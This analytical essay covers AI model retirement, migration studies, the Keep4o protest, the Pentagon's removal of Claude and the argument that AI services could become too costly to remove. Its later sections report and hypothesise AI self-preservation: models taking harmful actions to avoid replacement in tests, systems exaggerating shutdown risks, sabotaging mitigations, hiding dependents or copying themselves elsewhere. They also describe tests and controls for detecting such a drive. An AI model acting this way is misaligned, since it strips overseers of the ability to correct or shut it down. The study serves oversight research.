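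Anthropic's commitment makes a retirement reversible, but it doesn't keep any application working. The company says the cost of offering models to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number, and it only hopes to make old ones available again at some point. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes that model, retired in January 2026, as the first to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. Paid users could still use it afterwards, and developers could ask for API access, according to the consultancy blog OwnYourAI. Other retired Claude models have had no such arrangement.

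Anthropic preserves model weights partly for its customers, but also because researchers lose the chance to study a model after its retirement and because the company is concerned about the models' welfare. It adds that in some tests, Claude models facing replacement were motivated to take harmful actions to avoid it. That would be evidence that the models have a drive to avoid replacement, but retirement would cause difficulties for customers even if the models had no such drive.

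Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so a customer can download a copy that the developer can't withdraw. The customer then has to provide the computers, keep the surrounding software secure and make sure somebody remains responsible for it. Many customers prefer to rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, so they again depend on a company that can withdraw it. DigitalOcean, for example, retires models from its platform, and requests for them then fail. These customers can still move to another host and run the identical model there.

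### When applications move to a new model

The best evidence of what retirement does to applications comes from *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026). Kim searched GitHub for commits (recorded changes to a project's code) that mentioned both a retired model and a word such as "migrate" or "deprecated", and found 22,555 in 17,703 projects between 2024 and September 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Of these, 3,933 concerned a model or service that the provider had shut down by the time of the study, and 72 percent of those commits were made after the shutdown date.

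Two researchers independently read 300 of the 5,139 commits and agreed that only 62 percent were genuine moves away from a retired model. The false matches included updates to lists of models and changes that merely mentioned a model. They were more common before shutdown than after, so correcting for them raises the late share to an estimated 82 percent (95 percent confidence interval 79 to 84).

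The median migration came 39 days after shutdown. Of the late migrations, those made after shutdown, only 9 percent came within a week, 27 percent within a month and 55 percent within three months. Popular projects were no faster than obscure ones. In the 85 projects that went through more than one retirement, the share of late migrations was 73 percent both the first time and afterwards, although after the first retirement the late migrations came sooner after shutdown.

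A late commit does not always mean that an application broke. The two researchers classed 40 percent of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a working product, 45 percent as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14 percent as tidying of model lists. If those proportions hold generally, about a third of all genuine migrations were repairs after a shutdown. Some of the other projects may have had no users at the time, or may have stopped calling the model earlier and cleaned up the code later. So Kim's conclusion that a retirement typically leaves an application broken for weeks is too strong.

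Some failures were hard to notice. In about 8 percent of the genuine migrations, the program had caught the error and carried on with an empty result, an apology or a made-up answer. One application for identifying dog breeds replied "Golden Retriever" to every photograph.

#### Effort by type of application

The work depends on how the application uses the model. Most of the projects only sent the model written instructions, called prompts. Others let the model call other programs, or used retrieval, in which the application looks up documents and gives them to the model. A few used a fine-tuned model, which had been trained further on the customer's own examples.

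| Type of application | Migrations | Median files changed | Median lines added | Share after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Model calls other programs | 506 | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Retrieval | 307 | 7 | 155 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 | 65% |

These figures include the false matches. Among the migrations the researchers confirmed, prompt-only applications still needed about seven lines, and the other three types needed between 224 and 411. The ranking of those three is uncertain, but all of them take far more work than a change of name.

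Counting lines of code also leaves out the work of testing. A developer can swap one model's name for another's in a minute and then need a week to check whether the answers are still good enough. Only 4.5 percent of all the matched commits mentioned a set of tests for this, and 8 percent changed the prompts. Many developers probably skipped the testing or did it without recording it.

Few projects left the provider that had retired their model. Of the migrations with a named destination, 8 percent were to a different provider, and another 16 percent added a second provider while keeping the first. Projects whose applications had broken were no more likely to leave than the others. Among these projects, providers therefore lost few customers by retiring models at short notice.

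All of this evidence comes from public code. Kim's search can't show whether a bank's private applications have better monitoring or more forgotten programs. It also misses projects that changed models without naming the old one and projects that never changed models. GitHub limits how many results a search returns, so the data for the busiest months are incomplete.

#### Whether longer notice helps

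Kim compares retirements with different notice periods. An estimated 89 percent of migrations away from Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, came after shutdown. The figure was 13 percent for OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building chat assistants that closed on 26 August 2026 after a year's notice.

The 13 percent figure is too low because the data end only about a month after that shutdown. Out of every 100 migrations in the data, 87 were on time and 13 were late. If those 13 are only 27 percent of the late migrations that will eventually appear, the full number of late ones is about 48. Adding the 87 on-time migrations gives a total of 135, of which roughly 36 percent are late.

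The 89 percent figure is corrected for false matches, but the 13 percent figure apparently isn't, since Kim's figures for Anthropic's separate retirements average out to the uncorrected 86 percent. Correcting for false matches raised the late share for OpenAI as a whole from 50 to 66 percent. If the Assistants API needs the same correction, its late share rises from 36 percent to a little over half. That is still well below 89 percent, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the original figures.

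Kim's estimate, from a statistical model of individual commits, implies that the odds of a late migration fall by 60 to 65 percent each time the notice doubles. The Assistants API probably accounts for much of this effect. The study lists five other OpenAI retirements, with about six to eight months' notice. Before any correction, 78 percent of their migrations were late, compared with 86 percent for Anthropic's retirements. In one of the five, which had 183 days' notice, 97 percent were late.

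Tripling the notice from two months to six therefore seems to have made little difference, and only the year-long notice coincided with a large difference. But that notice was for the Assistants API, which was not a model, and its users had to rewrite their code instead of just changing a model name. They may have started early because they knew the job was big. One case isn't enough to separate that effect from the effect of a longer notice.

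### The shutdowns of late 2026

On 22 April 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would shut down many older models on 23 October, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and the first version of GPT-4o, along with fine-tuned versions of several of them. Kim calls this the largest such notice to date.

OpenAI's deprecation notice had mistakes. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers pointed out that it listed a GPT-4 model that OpenAI had already shut down in March. OpenAI also had to correct the notice to say that a widely used model for searching text was staying. A speech model disappeared from the official list and then came back. Anyone who had planned from the first version would have had to check it again.

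OpenAI went ahead with the shutdown on the planned date, as *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported four days later. Nobody seems to have published a count of the applications that failed. None of the thread titles in the forum's deprecation category up to 17 November mentions an application that the shutdown broke, but this is only mildly reassuring because the owner of a forgotten application is unlikely to post there. If these migrations follow the pattern Kim found, about three-quarters of the late fixes were still to come a month after the shutdown, so nobody will be able to measure the effect properly until 2027.

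Customers with fine-tuned models complained most bitterly, because their models stop working when OpenAI retires the underlying one and they have to repeat the training. One said it would make more sense to move to open models than to fine-tune with OpenAI again. OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service, and existing customers will not be able to start new training on it after 6 January 2027.

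The next large shutdown, of the original GPT-5 models and o3, is due on 11 December 2026. Moving can change an application's running costs, as the prices in TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) show. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. Suppose an application reads a billion tokens a month and writes 100 million:

| Model | Monthly cost |
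|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, which is closing | $450 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, the recommended replacement | $1,500 |
| GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper alternative | $150 |

The customer would save $300 a month if the cheaper replacement is good enough and pay $1,050 more if it isn't. Finding out requires testing both. Some settings have also changed. Neither replacement supports the setting "minimal", which told GPT-5 to reason as little as possible.

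### GPT-4o and the Keep4o movement

People can depend on a model without writing any code. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's standard model for 451 days from May 2024. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from the models users could choose. Many users protested, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, assured them of ample notice before any future retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026).

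On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had previously brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as developing creative ideas, and preferred its conversational style. By the time of the announcement, only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Users protested, but this time OpenAI did not change its decision.

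After retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI kept it in the API, where users with some technical skill could still reach it. But four days later OpenAI removed the version that ChatGPT had used most recently from the API, and the remaining versions are due to close on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's published notice periods apply to the API, so they did not protect ChatGPT users.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied what the protesters wanted. Wu collected 61,846 public posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026, excluding replies and reposts. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, then sorted them by subject, by the reasons they gave and by what they asked for. About 57,400 posts had enough text to classify, and 22,879 of these gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing a change to it. A post could have up to two reasons:

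| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust or a continuing relationship with the model | 37% |
| Its style and the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights or fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support or a history of working together | 11% |

People called for openness and accountability from OpenAI in 46 percent of the posts that contained a demand, and for access to the model in 42 percent. They asked for a fairer transition, with more notice or a better substitute, in about 12 percent, and for compensation in only 1 percent. Just over 2 percent of all the classified posts were mainly about alternatives.

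People who tried GPT-5 and liked it had no reason to post under #keep4o, so these percentages describe the protest movement and not GPT-4o's users in general. The 6,270 accounts posted almost ten times each on average, so a few very active people may have had a large effect on the results. Even if every account belonged to a daily user of GPT-4o, they would make up only about 6 percent of Fortune's estimate. The posts also can't show what people did afterwards, such as leaving ChatGPT or getting used to its newer models.

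The sorting of the posts is also uncertain. Wu has checked the reasons for 200 posts, using five AI models and one person. The person agreed moderately to substantially with the majority of the models on the main categories. Nobody has yet checked the demands or subjects in the same way.

Still, the reasons suggest why a model that is better on paper may not satisfy someone who relies on an old one. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the update flattered users too much, and the company later presented GPT-5's lower risk of unhealthy emotional reliance as an improvement. Some users valued the warmth that OpenAI wanted to reduce, so a replacement that fully satisfied them might have kept what the company considered a fault.

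VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's view that the protest was a sign of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. If so, GPT-4o did not need to aim at staying in use to gain defenders. OpenAI retired it despite the protest, when only a small share of users still chose it.

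### Making retirement less disruptive

A longer notice period is the simplest remedy, though the evidence for it is weaker than Kim suggests. It helps most when the customer has a lot to do, such as retraining a fine-tuned model. A developer who only has to change a model name may put it off for six months as easily as for two. Longer notice also requires the provider to keep computers available for a model that fewer and fewer people use. A reasonable compromise would be a year's notice for fine-tuned models and less for ordinary ones.

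Providers could also do more to get notices to the right people. They now rely mainly on e-mail and their websites, and Kim found developers who learned of a retirement only when their requests failed. An e-mail to the person who opened the account is useless if that person was a contractor who has since left. Kim recommends putting a warning in every response from a model that is due to be retired, so that the warning reaches any program still using the model. OpenAI already lets a program look up a model's shutdown date. A company could use that date to make its routine tests fail 60 days beforehand, which would be harder to ignore than a line in a log.

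Neither measure would reach an undeclared dependent that only reads the application's output. Some weeks before the shutdown, a provider could find more of the unmonitored programs by refusing requests for an hour or two, as Google does with its internal systems. Programs that hide errors, like the one for dog breeds, would probably still go undetected.

#### Layers for changing models

A switching layer is code that sits between an application and the models it uses, and routes each request to one of them. When a provider retires a model, an engineer changes one setting in the layer instead of editing every program. Duke University's gateway, for instance, lets users enter the name "duke-current" instead of a particular model's name (Duke OIT, *Action Required*, 2026).

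Make, a company whose product links other online services together, has chosen replacements for some retired AI models and left customers to replace others. When OpenAI closed several GPT-4 models in March 2026, Make automatically sent its customers' requests to GPT-4.1 (*OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*). When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in June, Make told customers to choose a new model themselves or their automated tasks would fail (*Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*). Even with Make's product between customers and the models, somebody still had to choose a replacement. GPT-4.1 closes in January 2027, so the customers Make moved in March will soon have to move again.

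In Kim's data, 70 percent of migrations in projects that already had a switching layer came after shutdown, compared with 72 percent in projects without one. Kim concludes that a layer makes the fix smaller but not quicker. The study's medians don't show a smaller fix, since projects with a layer added 20 lines and those without added eight, though the projects with a layer may have been larger. The comparison also misses cases where a layer works well, because there is no commit for Kim to find if the layer reroutes requests automatically or an engineer changes a setting outside the code.

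Automatic switching has the same drawback as Google's rerouting, because nobody has tested the new model and it may behave differently. It is better suited to an application that drafts e-mails for a person to check than to one that approves insurance claims. For applications like the insurance one, it would be safer to keep a tested replacement ready and let a person decide when to switch.

A second provider also protects against losing a model without notice. In summer 2026, a suspension left users of Claude Fable 5 without it for about 18 days. Nobody seems to have published a measure of the effect on them. A company with a tested substitute could have kept working, while one that had planned only for retirements would have had no time to prepare.

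#### Exit and switching duties in the EU

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to plan for losing a supplier. If an outside computing service supports a critical or important function, the firm must have a tested plan for leaving it, and the contract must provide for a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running.

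DORA could help a bank that uses a hosted model to detect fraud, because the bank would have to find and test an alternative before it needed one. The transition period is less certain to protect the bank, because a provider might argue that it sells access to its models in general and can retire any one of them without ending the service. A bank that relies on a particular model would benefit from naming that model in the contract.

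The EU's Data Act makes it easier to leave a provider, which few of the projects in Kim's study wanted to do, but it does not help customers keep using a model that the provider is about to switch off. Its switching rules, which have applied since September 2025, require providers of cloud and similar services to let customers leave on no more than two months' notice and take their data with them. The Act also bans switching charges from January 2027. It covers a particular model API only if the API counts as a data processing service under the Act. Even then, the customer can take away prompts, records and training examples, but not the provider's model.

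## Judging whether AI services could become too costly to remove

AI providers regularly retire old models, while the Department of Defense has been trying to retire System 3 since 2000. AI could still become entrenched, because customers who lose one model usually move to another, so an AI system still does the work. Several writers on AI risk worry that people could come to depend on AI so heavily for a task that they couldn't stop using it, even if it harmed them.

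An AI service is an AI system that performs a bounded task for a user or for another system, such as assessing insurance claims. The argument that such services could become too costly to remove has four premises:

1. Programs, organisations and people come to depend on AI services.
2. Meanwhile, the skills and older systems that used to do the same work decay.
3. Removing a service therefore costs more and more, until the cost exceeds what anyone with the power to remove it will pay.
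4. None of this requires the service to have a drive to keep itself running.

If all four are true, harmful AI services could stay in use even if they did nothing to prevent their own shutdown. This version combines the ideas of several writers, who emphasise different parts of it.

### Where the argument comes from

*Can't we just unplug it?* (2023), by the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut, grew out of a question that officials at the British foreign ministry had asked him. He lists six properties that make a system hard to unplug:

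- **Rapidity:** it becomes powerful before anyone can react.
- **Imperceptibility:** nobody notices its power, or the harm it does, until too late.
- **Robustness:** it has no single point of failure, so somebody has to find and stop every part.
- **Dependence:** removing it would damage other things that people value.
- **Defence:** it can deter or defeat an attempt to remove it, for example with weapons, propaganda or legal protection.
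- **Expansionism:** it copies itself or grows.

Any one of these obstacles, if strong enough, makes a system very hard to remove. Dependence makes removal less desirable and gives the people it would hurt a reason to oppose it. Sourbut expected dependence to be the first of these obstacles to arise for AI, and thought emotional dependence might be as important as economic dependence. The protests over GPT-4o two years later fit that prediction, although OpenAI retired the model anyway.

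In *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, GideonF (2025) argues most directly that AI could become too costly to remove even without a drive to resist shutdown. He or she assumes that engineers have learned to build AI systems that shut down when asked and never try to prevent it, then describes eight ways people could still permanently lose their influence over civilisation. In one, AI is part of so much of the economy that nobody dares to switch it off, and the old backup systems can no longer do what a more complicated world needs. People who profit from this arrangement lobby to keep it and eventually defend it for its own sake.

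Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI replaced most of these, a government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as often happens in countries that rely on oil revenue. This could happen without anyone planning it or the AI systems seeking power.

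Gradual disempowerment concerns institutions that stop depending on people, while entrenchment concerns people who depend on AI. But gradual disempowerment could strengthen the third premise, because if ordinary people lose influence, fewer of those harmed by an AI service will be able to remove it.

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* gives the best support for the fourth premise. Omohundro's argument for a survival drive applies to systems whose goals extend into the future. Google's translation program has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, so planning for its own survival would waste effort, however intelligent it became. Drexler thinks people can divide nearly all practical work into bounded tasks like this one.

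He still expects AI systems collectively to have a "tropism" towards self-preservation. Biologists use the word for movements that need no intention, such as a plant's growth towards light. People keep software that is useful to them, so an AI system "can best avoid being scrapped by providing valuable services". System 3 has likewise lasted because it pays contractors.

### Losing the ability to do without AI

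The second premise is that the alternatives get worse over time. Suppose an insurer hands the work of 400 claims assessors to an AI service and moves the assessors to other jobs. Each year, 10% of those still at the company leave, and training a replacement costs $50,000.

| Years since the change | Former assessors still at the company | Cost of rebuilding the team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | $2 million |
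| 5 | 236 | $8 million |
| 10 | 139 | $13 million |

The cost of rebuilding the team rises every year until all 400 assessors have left, then stays at $20 million however much longer the insurer waits. It could go higher only if the work itself grew or if nobody was left who could teach it. The latter could happen because the former assessors may have forgotten the job or know only rules that have since changed. Naur's point about programmers probably applies to assessors too, since a manual will not contain everything they knew.

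Skills can also decay before AI can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. If students expect AI to assess insurance claims within five years, few will train as assessors, and the shortage will give insurers another reason to adopt AI.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people's skills collapse suddenly once AI passes a certain level of capability, then recover far more slowly than they were lost. In the model, a society that delegates a task for ten years needs centuries of practice without AI to recover. That is hard to believe, since universities turn beginners into engineers within a few years. The result follows from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of people who stopped using AI. The paper proposes doing a fifth of the work without AI, a remedy that doesn't depend on the exact numbers. An insurer,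 for example, could have people assess claims without AI one day a week.

### Replacing a model version

The cost of removing something depends on the cheapest acceptable alternative. For the insurer, that alternative is different at each of three levels:

| What the insurer gives up | What would replace it | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| One version of a model | A newer version | Usually the provider |
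| A provider | Another provider's model | The insurer |
| AI for assessing claims | People or ordinary software | The insurer, though competitors may make it too expensive |

The evidence against entrenchment is strongest for model versions. The third premise concerns the burden that removal places on the decision-maker, and a provider that retires a hosted model bears very little of it because its customers have to do the migration. Kim's study found many applications that migrated late, but the delays did not keep the old models running.

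Open-weight models are an exception because each customer with a copy decides when to stop using it. A bank that built and tested forty programs around one copy might keep it for decades, for the same reasons other banks have kept their COBOL.

Providers' willingness to retire models does not refute the wider argument. When the insurer replaces one AI model with another, its former assessors still get no practice. After five replacements, the insurer may be very good at changing models but have nobody left who can assess a claim.

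### Replacing a provider

The US military's dispute with Anthropic was an unusually good test of whether a large organisation can remove an AI provider. In early March 2026 the Department of Defense declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had asked for explicit bans on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose.

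CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes a 6 March memo that gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The affected systems included some for nuclear weapons and missile defence. The Pentagon would consider exemptions only for mission-critical work with "no viable alternative".

Anthropic was then the only company whose models ran on the department's classified systems. In Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), mostly anonymous staff and contractors describe considerable resistance to the order. Some users were slow to comply, and others prepared to return to Claude if the dispute ended. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

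Removing Claude was difficult partly because people had used it to build other things. Palantir's Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, relied on prompts and workflows created with Claude Code. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) uses the term "software production lock-in" for an organisation's dependence on particular AI models to produce its software. Such an organisation can own all its programs and still have trouble changing them without the tool that wrote them.

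The department nevertheless made the change fairly quickly. By 11 September it was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The 180-day deadline had passed on 2 September, so the department was about a month late but well ahead of Saunders's estimate. Later that month a federal appeals court upheld the ban, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

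Removing Claude was therefore expensive but still possible, because somebody with the authority to order it was willing to accept the cost. The case may make removal look easier than it usually is, because Anthropic had announced its defence contract only eight months before the ban, and a defence secretary can give orders that most managers can't. The number of exemptions the department granted would measure entrenchment better than users' complaints, since each exemption would identify work for which officials accepted that there was no substitute.

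#### Competition between providers

*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that companies can change AI providers more easily than they can change older business software. Several providers offer comparable models, and a company that writes its own applications keeps the code when it moves. The paper also predicts that companies that buy finished software will have less freedom, because vendors are adding AI features that make it harder to leave.

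*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) is more pessimistic. It points out that few companies can afford to build the largest models, and that a customer that changes provider may have to repeat its training and testing, rebuild its workflows and teach its staff new tools. Both papers could be right about different customers, since an application that only sends prompts is easy to move and Maven evidently was not.

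*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) suggests ways to measure the difference, including the cost of retraining, how easily prompts transfer to other services, and how often customers switch. The switching rate is hard to interpret by itself. Few of the projects in Kim's study left their provider, but some may have stayed because they were satisfied. A better test would be to measure how many customers leave soon after their provider raises its prices or becomes less reliable.

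### Doing without AI

The Department of Defense was deploying other companies' AI models while it removed Claude, so its experience is weak evidence about whether it could stop using AI altogether. But an official told Military Times that staff had gone back to searching some large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel. They could do this because they had used Claude for only a short time and still knew the old method, but after ten years they might not be able to.

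No organisation seems to have reported trying and failing to remove AI from a task. That isn't much reassurance, because few have had a reason to try and the services are new. By comparison, System 3 was 36 years old when the department first announced its retirement.

The third premise is more plausible here than for a model or a provider. Competition between providers doesn't help, because a competing model can't restore lost skills. An insurer may also be unable to return to human assessors unless its rivals do the same, since its costs would rise and it would lose customers to them. GideonF compares the general problem to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each organisation does best if the others give up their AI systems while it keeps its own. They may therefore all keep their systems, even if they would be better off giving them up together.

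A law could make every insurer stop using AI for assessments at once. But the regulator would need to know that there were enough assessors to take over, and the insurers would have good reason to say there weren't.

#### Whether AI can make removal cheaper

AI has already reduced the cost of translating old code, and it might also make AI services easier to remove. Before removing an AI service, an insurer could use a coding model to turn the service's usual decisions into an ordinary program with fixed rules. This should work well for a task like calculating a pension, but it would work badly for deciding whether a photograph shows real storm damage. People use AI for that kind of judgement because they can't write down the rules.

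If it worked, the insurer would no longer need AI to assess claims, but it might need AI to maintain the new program. That could still be an improvement, because a program with fixed rules keeps running if the coding model becomes unavailable, and the insurer would have time to find another model or hire a programmer.

#### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. In those accounts, each loss of human influence leads to more losses, and almost nothing counters them. But people who lose work to machines have often organised against them, from the Luddites who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 to the screenwriters who demanded limits on AI in 2023. Countries also regulate AI differently, so a loss of skills in one may not happen everywhere.

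The objection is strong against any claim that disempowerment is inevitable. It is weaker against entrenchment, because Jedlička also expects a bloc of "AI-loyalists" to form among people whose living depends on the industry. They would have money and political influence. Resistance could get some services removed before many people depend on them, but it might come too late for others.

David Manheim raises a different objection in a comment on GideonF's post. He argues that even today, a majority of citizens can't reliably make a company turn off a data centre, so people's inability to remove a technology isn't new or specific to AI. He is right that a lack of control isn't enough to establish the argument. The argument also requires the cost of removal to grow as AI spreads, and nobody has yet measured that cost for the same AI service over many years.

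### When dependence does harm

A service may be hard to remove simply because it does its job well, so dependence on it is not in itself a harm. People depend on electricity, for example, and few would be better off without it.

It also matters who suffers the harm. Suppose the insurer's AI service wrongly rejects valid claims. The customers lose money and the insurer saves it, so the insurer would keep the service even if removing it were free. A fine would be the obvious remedy. Entrenchment explains a different case, in which the insurer wants to remove the service but can't afford to.

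Drexler describes a harder case, in which AI services please the people they harm, as some games and personalised news feeds already do. The people who would gain most from removing such a service may defend it. Outsiders who want to remove it would then have to argue that they understand the users' interests better than the users do. Sometimes they will be right, but they could also be wrong about a service that people have sensible reasons to value.

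Even a useful service can turn out to be harmful later, so it is worth paying to keep removal possible. Suppose a service produces $10 million of benefit a year, but there is a 5 percent chance that it also does $30 million of unnoticed damage a year. If it does, the net harm is $20 million a year, which has a present value of $400 million at a 5 percent discount rate. If the owner discovered the damage and could remove the service for $50 million, doing so would save $350 million. The ability to remove it is therefore worth 5 percent of $350 million, or $17.5 million.

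This assumes that somebody discovers the damage at once and that the owner has to pay for it. If the damage were discovered late, or if most of it fell on other people, the owner would have less reason to spend the money. As with unemployment systems, a regulator may have to require a backup that no single company would choose to pay for.

### How dependency and a drive could combine

A service can gain dependents without intending to, because of how its developers built it. Suppose a company has 100 AI services, and ten of them write their results to a shared file that other programs can easily read. Other programs quickly come to depend on those ten. Each year managers scrap only 10 percent of them, compared with 30 percent of the others.

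| Year | Ordinary services left | Services with a shared file left | Share with a shared file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 5 | 15 | 6 | 28% |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 58% |

The percentages use unrounded numbers. After ten years, most surviving services are ones that tend to attract dependents, although nobody preferred them for that reason. If developers copy the survivors when they build new services, this tendency will spread further.

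GideonF suggests that similar selection could eventually produce systems that resist shutdown. Even an AI system that is indifferent to being shut down has other goals, and pursuing them may occasionally interfere with shutdown. For example, an agent that moves its work onto spare computers to finish faster would be harder to switch off completely. If such systems last longer and developers base later ones on them, this interference could become more common with each generation.

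Drexler disagrees about where selection leads. In a later essay, *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026), he argues that animals have survival drives because evolution removed animals that failed to survive. Developers, he says, instead adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs its tasks well, and staying in use is not one of those tasks. He compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing, often making them worse at surviving in the wild.

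Drexler accepts that AI systems could have a drive to survive. Models learn from text by and about people who want to stay alive, and they can imitate that behaviour. Developers can also build systems with lasting goals. Drexler calls such cases contingent, meaning they result from choices that developers could make differently. He worries most that selection will produce systems that are very good at pleasing people and harm them in the process.

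Pleasing people is also a good way to get them to depend on a service, so Drexler's view supports the entrenchment argument even though it casts doubt on the idea that AI services would have a drive to stay in use. The difference between entrenchment and such a drive can become small. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to maximise the number of subscribers who renew. The chatbot might learn to talk people out of cancelling, and it would then have acquired at least a weak drive to stay in use from an ordinary business target.

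Drexler's argument also leaves open what companies will choose to build. In a 2019 review of Drexler's report, the blogger Scott Alexander found it plausible that services could remain free of drives. But he suspected there would be pressure to build agents with their own goals, because they would be more effective at some work. He also wondered whether training AI systems in simulated worlds might produce drives by accident, as evolution did in animals. Researchers have since observed AI models acting to avoid shutdown in some tests, so such drives are more than a theoretical possibility.

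An AI system that people depend on and that also has a drive to preserve itself would be harder to remove than a system with only one of these traits. It would have a reason to seek more dependents, who would then have a reason to protect it. GideonF describes how a few self-preserving systems could exaggerate the risks of shutting them down, or sabotage attempts to reduce those risks. People who relied on the systems would be inclined to believe the exaggerated claims.

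### Telling a drive from dependency

An owner who has trouble removing an AI system needs to know the cause, because the remedies are different. Three questions help to separate them:

| Question | If only dependency keeps it in use | If the system has a drive |
|---|---|---|
| Who resists its removal? | Users, staff and suppliers | The system, perhaps through people it has persuaded |
| Does resistance end once all the dependents have moved? | Yes | No |
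| Does the system behave differently when it learns of its shutdown? | No | Probably, if it can do anything about it |

By the first test, the Pentagon's difficulty in removing Claude looks like dependency. The people Military Times described as resisting thought Claude was better than the alternatives, and they gave ordinary reasons such as lost productivity. But this test can miss a system's drive to avoid removal, because a persuasive system could get its users to object on its behalf. An investigator would have to find out whether the system had encouraged them, for instance by reading its conversations from before and after it learned of the plan to remove it.

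The second test is the most informative, but it gives an answer only after the owner has done most of the work, and it can raise a false alarm. If programs keep calling a system after its known dependents have moved, the most likely cause is an undeclared dependent, such as the forgotten annual job that a 90-day log would miss. The owner should trace the calls before concluding that the system is generating them itself.

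The third test can be run first, and it works best as an experiment. The owner runs many copies of the system on the same task and tells half of them that they will be shut down, and the other half that an unrelated system will be. The second group is needed because any news of a shutdown might change how a system behaves. A system that starts writing notes for its successor may only be helping with the handover. It would be much more worrying if the system copied its own files to another computer without permission.

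Even if none of 200 copies resisted shutdown in an experiment, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, or 15 of every 1,000 agents an owner shut down. A capable model might also recognise the experiment and behave better than it would in normal use.

#### Remedies

To address dependency, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends independent fallback systems, people who keep the necessary expertise, and tested transition procedures. A second service that uses the same provider's model would fail along with the first if that model failed, so it doesn't count as an independent fallback.

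The insurer could keep 40 of its 400 assessors and give them a random tenth of the claims. They would stay in practice and could train others in an emergency. The company could also use their decisions to check the AI service regularly, which might reveal that it was rejecting valid claims. At $80,000 each, the 40 assessors would cost $3.2 million a year, which the company would have to weigh against the value of being able to stop using the service.

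These measures would not remove a drive; developers would have to do that by changing how they train the system or limiting what it can do. An owner can keep the shutdown controls on computers the system can't reach, give it only the permissions its task requires, and watch for attempts by the system to get more. None of this would help to remove System 3, which has no drive.

If the owner can't rule out that the system has a drive to stay in use, it makes sense to restrict its access before moving its dependents, because the migration gives it time to interfere. The owner should also avoid relying on the system to list its own dependents. An AI service may well be the quickest way to compile that list, but a system with such a drive could leave some out, and their failures after the shutdown would be a strong argument for switching it back on.
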